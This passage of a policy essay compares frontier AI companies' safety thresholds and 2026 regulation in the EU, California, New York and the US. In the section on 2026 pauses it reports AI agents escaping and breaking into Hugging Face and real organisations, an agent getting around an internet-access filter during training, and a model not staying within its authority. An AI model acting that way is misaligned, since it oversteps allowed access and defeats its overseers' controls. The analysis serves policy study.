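| Meta | 21% | 22% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | F | D |

The two rankings mostly agree, although SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind and the institute puts it well behind. SaferAI attributes the difference to its narrower focus on written commitments. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both graders want companies to adopt measurable thresholds, and the institute's panel includes Stuart Russell, who has argued for a numerical limit on extinction risk. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect the pauses and incidents later that summer.

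### Thresholds that are too high

An outsider can rarely prove that a company has set its threshold too high, because companies seldom explain how they chose it. In an evidence sheet on the 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI doesn't give its method, and that Anthropic described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic shared a more detailed list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations. That is a reasonable precaution, since the list could help someone build a weapon, but it also prevents most critics from judging the threshold.

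xAI's thresholds are easier to judge because they contain numbers. Its August 2025 framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If every attempt had a separate 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would get an answer with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and getting one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but the limit doesn't look strict. For loss of control, xAI requires a model to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases in a standard test called MASK, so a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass. The institute adds that xAI doesn't connect either number to a particular threat or safeguard, so nobody can tell what risk each number corresponds to.

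### Risks without an owner

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Future of Being Human paper by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard, compares the voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with the documents these companies later published to comply with the law. Maynard revised the paper from a draft he had produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he examines.

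His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, rated persuasion risk from low to critical, as it did cybersecurity risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list of risk categories to three, dropping persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit a framework about specified severe harms, and that it would rely on its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

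Then, in May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks with their own tiers. Regulators had begun to influence which risks OpenAI listed, and according to Future of Being Human, little suggests that the danger of manipulation had suddenly grown in the intervening year.

Maynard argues that a company tends to keep a risk in its own framework if the risk is measurable and severe enough, auditors can check it, and managing it doesn't cost too much compared with what rivals spend. He calls the gap between the company's list of risks and the regulators' list the "safety differential". OpenAI's decision to rely on usage policies is defensible, since a threshold may be a poor tool for a harm that builds up slowly and is hard to test. But usage policies don't commit the company to a particular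 response at a particular point, so outsiders have less to hold it to.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its list too, adding the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them and removing radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. The new policy doesn't explain the removals, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

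Companies do worse at looking for risks that nobody has thought of. Nine of the twelve in SaferAI's study scored 0% on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. In its first framework, OpenAI set up a team effort to find new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the later version leaves this out.

### Generous readings of the evidence

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave an unusual reason for changing its policy in 2026. The old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic was in effect admitting that its own rules made it harder to assess evidence honestly.

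Anthropic says that when it was unsure, it assumed the worst and applied the safeguards. It gives the example of biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. By its own account, however, the resulting ASL-3 protections came at a reasonable cost, so the example shows only that Anthropic reads evidence cautiously when the cost of doing so is reasonable.

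The threshold for automated research was a harder test. Under the old policy, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher would have required Anthropic to write a full argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026 Anthropic made the admittedly subjective judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. The new policy, published the same month, removed the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the higher threshold, which by then no longer required a pause. This fits the theory that companies are franker about a threshold when crossing it obliges them to do less, though Anthropic's models had also improved by then.

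OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical is the best evidence on the other side. The company read an ambiguous definition against its own interest, and the rating was expensive. One case can't show how often companies do this. Companies don't announce that they have wrongly placed a model below a threshold, so the public mostly hears about the cautious decisions.

### Rules that change

Every framework needs revising, and a revision that loosens a rule may correct a mistake. Outsiders can judge such a revision mainly by its timing and the company's stated reasons.

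xAI's timing was poor. A draft of its framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July, and according to Stelling and colleagues the model's results in hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several promises, including one to notify law enforcement. None of this proves that xAI changed the rule to suit the model, but a company that wanted to would have done much the same thing.

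Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 without explaining several changes. The earlier version gave the example of a model that doubled the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The new one is vaguer, referring only to acceleration beyond "historical rates". It also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. But the revision also broadened the framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

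OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

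Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 50%. OpenAI would then need to block only 51% to remain more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent a drop that large, but OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model anyway. The clause stops two companies from undercutting each other in turn, because neither may fall below the other, but the least careful company can still lower the minimum for everyone else.

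Some version of the clause may still be right, since strict safeguards at OpenAI achieve little if attackers can use a competitor's model. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether this was the case, at a time when weaker safeguards would help it compete.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, omits this promise. Anthropic had also planned to protect its more capable models against theft by foreign states, but in version 3.0 this protection became a recommendation for the whole industry.

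Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It had hoped that governments and other companies would act when a model crossed a threshold, but its thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company couldn't provide some of the safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND concludes that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

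These reasons are plausible, but most of them don't support dropping the promise. A company with an ambiguous threshold can rewrite it, or treat a model that may have crossed it as if it had. And a lack of adequate safeguards is exactly when Anthropic had promised to stop. The argument about rivals does support the change. Anthropic believes that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. That could be true, but any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument.

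The promise had always been weaker than it sounded because it contained an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still believed the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

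The main change is therefore that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strict ones and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to try seriously to match any rival's safeguard that works better at a similar cost. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, which must cover internal models that pose significant extra risk and explain why the company decided to proceed.

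Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise, it could have honoured it and perhaps fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that each model added little risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical of the policy, but he writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially breaking commitments now shows "higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

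Anthropic's honesty is an advantage, and xAI and Google DeepMind gave outsiders much less explanation to challenge. But a promise that a company may openly withdraw once it becomes burdensome doesn't protect the public much, however well the company explains its decision. Anthropic could also have replaced its promise with firmer ones than it did. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum budget for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain level.

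### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

A picture caption in the Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* makes the broader accusation that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The caption doesn't name a source, and none of the main comparisons of frameworks supports the figure.

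The caption may combine two separate findings. METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. This matches the first half of the caption, but METR didn't say that the nine companies had moved their thresholds. The second half resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, in which reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported this as a finding about four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta).

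The four-company version of the claim is better supported, but it is about promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that these companies had weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally, which a company can do without changing its risk threshold. According to SaferAI, xAI also loosened its framework, bringing the total to five. Five of twelve companies is still a poor record, especially since the five include the most capable developers.

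### What made companies stop in 2026

Companies also held back training and releases in 2026, at considerable cost and without a court or regulator forcing them to. That counts in favour of self-regulation. But a threshold is supposed to stop a company before something goes wrong, so it matters whether a threshold or an accident caused each pause.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved. OpenAI restricted Astra in early August under its own risk threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" at that level until it has adequate safeguards, so the company was following a rule it had written more than a year earlier.

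OpenAI announced a two-week pause on 18 August because of the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra. The pause covered some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. The remedies suggest that the incident had a large influence on the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter isolation, network access and permissions across OpenAI's research systems, which would address the way the agents escaped. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

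An incident also prompted the next pause. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Neither account describes a model crossing a published threshold.

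OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October is harder to classify. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Nothing had gone wrong outside the company, so OpenAI was acting in advance, as a threshold is meant to make developers do. But OpenAI hadn't published how reliably a model must stay within those limits. It applied its general standard that safeguards be sufficient, and another company with the same results might have released the model.

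Anthropic's pauses followed incidents involving its own models. On 30 July it disclosed that the models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured hacking tests, the earliest in April. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The pauses probably had little to do with a threshold, since Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from its policy in February.

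| Restraint in 2026 | Prewritten threshold | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Yes | Not the stated reason |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning in August | Yes, in part | Yes, in part |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and riskier training | No sign of one | Yes |
| OpenAI suspends training with tools in September | No sign of one | Yes |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Only the general standard for safeguards | No, internal tests |

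OpenAI's threshold worked for a danger that the company had described in advance and could test for. The incidents mostly involved how models behaved inside the company's own training and testing systems, which its tiers didn't measure. Frameworks may still have helped in those cases. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI planned to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework, so the document provided a review procedure even though it had no threshold for that kind of incident.

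Stopping after an incident is much better than carrying on, and the lessons may prevent a worse one. But a general policy of waiting for an incident before stopping relies on the first one being small. OpenAI had time to react after a break-in at a software company, but a developer might not have that time after the release of an engineered virus.

The incidents also changed what the heads of these companies were willing to say. In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, because he thought models were too weak to act independently or do much damage. In September 2026 he argued that the industry should slow down whenever safeguards can't keep pace, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. Business Standard attributes the change partly to recent incidents involving existing models. Earlier that year Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option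 of a coordinated pause, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped too. The Future of Life Institute objected that those proposals didn't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

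## The case for governments setting thresholds, and what their laws do

The companies that endorsed a coordinated pause did not say who would call it. One answer is that governments should make such decisions, including how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. The EU, California and New York now have laws on frontier AI, and the White House has an accord with six companies. But these texts mostly call for companies to manage their risks and let them decide how much risk to accept.

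### Harm to people who aren't customers

A company that sells unsafe ladders loses business because the people injured are its customers. But much of the harm people fear from frontier AI would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model, so they can't punish its developer by switching to a rival, and the customers who could switch may be satisfied with it.

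The patients could sue, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The public's expected loss is

0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion.

Even if the courts made the company pay until it was bankrupt, its owners could expect to lose only

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million,

a fortieth of the damage. A government threshold applies before the disaster, so it works even if the company couldn't pay afterwards.

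### Rules for every competitor

Suppose two developers have each finished a model whose safeguards need three more months of work. The table shows one developer's profit, which depends on what its rival does.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Company releases early | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion |

Releasing early earns the company $300 million or $400 million more than waiting would, depending on what the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release early and make $700 million each, when each would have made $1 billion if both had waited. A law that fined companies more than $400 million for releasing early would leave both richer and the public safer.

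Neither company can get this result by making a promise, because the other could take advantage of it. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its commitment to pause. A government can bind both companies, as long as both operate where its law applies. If one company sells only in other countries, the two governments face the same problem as the two companies.

A regulator can also see more of the total risk, because it can require every developer to report estimates that competitors would be unlikely to share with each other.

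### Whose choice it is

The argument from legitimacy is that governments, unlike companies, answer to the people who bear the risk, so it doesn't depend on officials being wiser than executives. Governments already decide how much risk people must bear from roads, medicines and power stations. People can vote them out, courts can review their decisions, and regulators often have to publish their reasons and hear objections.

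This argument is strongest for dangers that stay within a country's borders. A hospital patient in Kenya has no more say over a law passed in Sacramento than over a policy written at OpenAI. Californian voters might also accept a risk that falls mostly on foreigners in return for local jobs and tax revenue. These problems weaken a single government's claim to set limits for the world, without strengthening a company's claim to do so.

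The argument for governments setting thresholds also applies to only part of the work. A legislature could decide how much harm is tolerable, an agency could translate that into capability thresholds, and developers could run most of the tests. Someone who thinks companies know their models best could accept this division of work.

### Expertise, speed, capture and elections

Critics doubt that governments know enough to set thresholds. Carnegie's study of California's law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), accepts that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. British nuclear operators also know their plants better than the regulator does, which is why they have to make the case for safety and the regulator only has to judge it. But judging it still takes skilled people, and governments must compete with AI companies to hire them. According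 to the study's credits, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles reports of AI incidents.

Governments are also slow. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, and waiting may leave society exposed. A sensible response is to put the parts that should last in the statute, such as the severity of harm the law is meant to prevent, and let an agency update the rest. California chose a slower arrangement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General write rules, but in the final one the state's Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature.

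Capture is harder to guard against. A regulator depends on companies for information, and its staff may hope to work for them, so it may come to see things as the industry does. Its approval could then reassure the public without making anyone safer. Large companies might also welcome expensive rules that keep out small competitors, though lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small firms. Lawmakers can make capture easier to notice by requiring the regulator to publish its reasoning, but outsiders may still struggle to tell whether a regulator was captured or persuaded by a good argument. For example, when California dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, the companies benefited, but critics had also called the requirement technically infeasible.

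A new administration can reverse its predecessor's policy. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to notify the government before training them and to report the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A later president could revoke a numerical limit set by executive order in the same way. Statutes are more durable than executive orders because a legislature has to vote to repeal them, while company policies are easier to change than either.

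These objections are good reasons to design a regulator carefully and to be modest about what it can measure. They are much weaker reasons to let companies choose the acceptable level of risk, because a company has a stronger financial interest in that choice than even a captured regulator does.

### Compute decides which models a law covers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the most capable models will cause harm widespread enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Biden's order.

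Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and so reach the EU's threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. They would take about 290 days to reach California's. A model trained for two months would therefore fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's law.

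Neither compute threshold defines how much risk is acceptable. A developer that crosses one takes on duties such as testing and reporting but may continue its work. Koessler and colleagues approve of using compute as a first filter in this way.

The EU's presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both errors. A developer may argue that a model above the line doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, or change the figure without a new law. It may need to change the figure because, as computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed line with models that are no longer near the frontier. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's rules on systemic risk had between 5 and 15 providers in mind, and they warned in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu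 that the figure of 10²⁵ may soon be unsuitable.

### The EU makes companies defend their own tiers

The AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't specify how far they must reduce them. It comes closest in a passage on codes of practice, which requires measures to be proportionate to the risks and to consider "their severity and probability". Koessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that risk thresholds could satisfy this requirement. The experts who wrote the code instead made capability tiers its minimum requirement.

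The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) is an unofficial online edition of the full text. Signatories commit to setting "systemic risk acceptance criteria", using them to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and deciding on that basis whether to develop, sell or use it. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, must find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

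CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on model capabilities and defined in advance, but that providers "get to determine the level of risk they deem acceptable themselves".

The Code also requires signatories to set tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. For each of the four dangers, at least one tier must be one the model has not reached. GPT-6 Astra has reached the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels, so if OpenAI relied on those levels to comply with the Code, it would have to add a third.

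A signatory must also explain why its tiers keep both each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin and, if it finds the risks unacceptable, improve its safeguards or withhold the model.

The Code therefore requires more of companies than most had required of themselves. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts it with the usual practice of comparing test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. But the Code doesn't provide a common unit to connect capability thresholds with risk estimates. A company may include a risk estimate in a tier or adopt a numerical limit, but a tier is only required to include capabilities.

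The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". A tier can be measurable without a numerical limit on risk, if a test shows whether a model has reached it. In METR's sample wording for companies to adapt, a model reaches an unacceptable tier if its risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". The developer again decides what "adequate" means, at least at first.

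### What the AI Office can reject

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a signatory's framework and a report on each model before it goes on the market. The developer doesn't need the Office's permission to release the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them.

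Some defects would be easy grounds for rejection, such as leaving out one of the four named dangers, writing a tier that nobody could test, or allowing no safety margin. Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from rejection on these grounds, because the Code itself states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A harder case would be a framework that has all the required parts but accepts too much risk. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 80% of dangerous requests, the developer calls the remaining risk acceptable, and the AI Office thinks they should stop 95%. The Act contains no figure to settle this. The Commission can evaluate the model itself and, if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can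 fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, more than the $400 million that either developer in the earlier example could gain by releasing early.

The Office has one other argument, which is that a developer's safeguards are weaker than its rivals'. The Code's safety chapter, as reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If rivals' safeguards stop 95% of the same requests, a developer that stops 80% will have trouble defending its choice. Comparing companies gives the Office a standard without requiring it to decide how many deaths are tolerable, but it works only if at least one developer is careful. If every developer's safeguards stop 80%, the comparison won't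 help the Office demand more.

In one place the Code compares models in the opposite direction. A signatory doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for a single model, since a thief would have little reason to steal it. But it has the problem of any moving baseline, because one company can lower the legal minimum for others by publishing a powerful model's weights.

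### California puts a number on severity only

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

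The definition specifies severity precisely but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material." One company could decide that a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is material, while another could decide that only a chance of 1 in 100 or more is. If the incident would kill 1,000 people and each company's risk is at its chosen limit, the first exposes the public to 0.01 expected deaths a year and the second to 10.

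The severity figure also leaves out harm that adds up across many smaller incidents. If criminals used a model in 500 separate attacks on hospitals, each causing $4 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A billion-dollar cyberattack would not count either if people directed the model throughout, unless the model had escaped control.

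Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. They must follow the framework and, within 30 days of any significant change, publish the new version and their reasons. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer in the earlier example could gain 400 times that maximum by releasing early, although a public finding that it had broken the law might cost it more than the penalty.

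A law that enforces companies' own promises can discourage precise ones. Suppose Company A promises never to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and Company B promises to use safeguards it considers appropriate. Both then release models whose risk they estimate at 2 in 10,000. The public faces the same estimated risk from each, but Company A could be fined for breaking its promise, while Company B probably hasn't broken its own.

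The law doesn't prevent a company from loosening its framework either. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law does require large companies to explain such changes publicly.

### What California can learn from its law

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The law's supporters think it is reasonable not to set an official risk limit at this stage. Singer and colleagues say the law is meant to produce evidence for later policies.

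This kind of verification can show that a company tested its model and applied the safeguards it had promised, but not that the promise was strict enough, because the law gives the state no standard to compare it with. Singer and colleagues identify how detailed frameworks must be as one of the decisions that will shape the law's effects for years. If California accepts a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards and says little more, inspectors will have almost nothing to verify.

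The study also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says it shouldn't be the last. That seems right, provided the state uses what it learns. Several years of incident reports could help officials choose a limit on likelihood, but the law doesn't require the legislature to adopt one.

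Lawmakers in California had earlier tried to regulate the level of risk. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. This is a risk threshold stated in words, and the courts would have had to interpret it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that he wanted rules informed by evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

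New York's legislature came closer to setting a threshold. The RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and made the law much more like California's SB 53. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, as SB 53 does. Singer and colleagues describe the framework in Illinois's bill, SB 315, as another inspired by SB 53.

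"Unreasonable" is no more exact than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but courts would have interpreted it instead of the companies themselves. Under the abandoned bans, a company that released a dangerous model might have had to persuade a court that the risk was reasonable, and a series of cases might gradually have clarified the word. Companies could fairly object that they wouldn't have known the standard until a judge applied it, possibly after a disaster.

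### A secret federal threshold

The US government sets one capability threshold itself. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, giving officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and cyber defence, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

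Developers can't train their models on the questions in a classified test, and the NSA can design the test around attacks and weaknesses that it wouldn't want to describe in public. The NSA can also raise or lower the threshold without legislation. These advantages are good answers to the complaints that governments lack expertise and move slowly.

But little happens when a model crosses the threshold. A developer may volunteer to let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems first. The order requires no safeguards, and it says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also covers only cyber capabilities.

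The secrecy is also a problem for anyone who wants governments to set thresholds because the choice belongs to the public, since voters can't debate a level they aren't allowed to know. The arrangement shows that a government agency can do the technical work of setting a capability threshold, but the company still decides how much risk to accept.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* confirms that both names refer to the same agreement.

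Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

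None of these commitments includes a threshold. A company must monitor its models' capabilities, but the quoted text sets no level of capability or risk at which the company must do more. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop 60% of dangerous requests and it does, the auditor could truthfully report that the filter is operating as intended. On thresholds, the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included them.

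Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to the firms to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

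Commentators disagree about the value of the joint commitment. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, disagrees in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stressing the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The independent auditors could be a real improvement, since most company frameworks had no independent check, but they can't make up for the lack of a standard.

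Officials held their first follow-up meeting with the signatories on 3 December 2026 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
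| 31 January 2027 | Aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they might use. The gap may not matter much, since auditors need time to prepare, but it is unclear who will write the standards and whether the public will see them. A threshold would most likely enter the accord through these standards, which could, for example, specify how often a safeguard may fail before a company has to restrict a model. The White House's account describes only controls that monitor alignment and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

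At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the methods that keep data secret. This is a qualitative judgement about acceptable risk, and CNA does not report a threshold behind it. Governments, like companies, evidently make such judgements informally even when they decline to set limits.

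### China's risk levels

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which official bodies revised in September 2025, proposes grading the risk of an AI system by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Because use and spread concern the world outside the laboratory, these grades are closer to risk tiers than the capability tiers of American companies are. But the framework is guidance, not law, and it describes its grades in words without setting a limit on the probability of harm.

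### Do these laws only enforce companies' own thresholds?

California's frontier AI law and the final version of New York's make developers publish thresholds of their own choosing and then keep to them. People often describe frontier AI laws in general this way, but the description fits laws elsewhere less well.

| Regime | What the government fixes | Who first decides how much risk is acceptable | What the authorities can do about it |
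|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Which models count, four dangers to cover, and the form of the tiers | The developer | Challenge the decision, ask for safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | Which models count, and how severe a catastrophe is | The developer | Penalise a developer that breaks its own framework |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The hacking ability that makes a model "covered" | The developer | Examine the model early, if the developer agrees |
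| White House accord | Four layers of control | The developer | Nothing legally enforceable |

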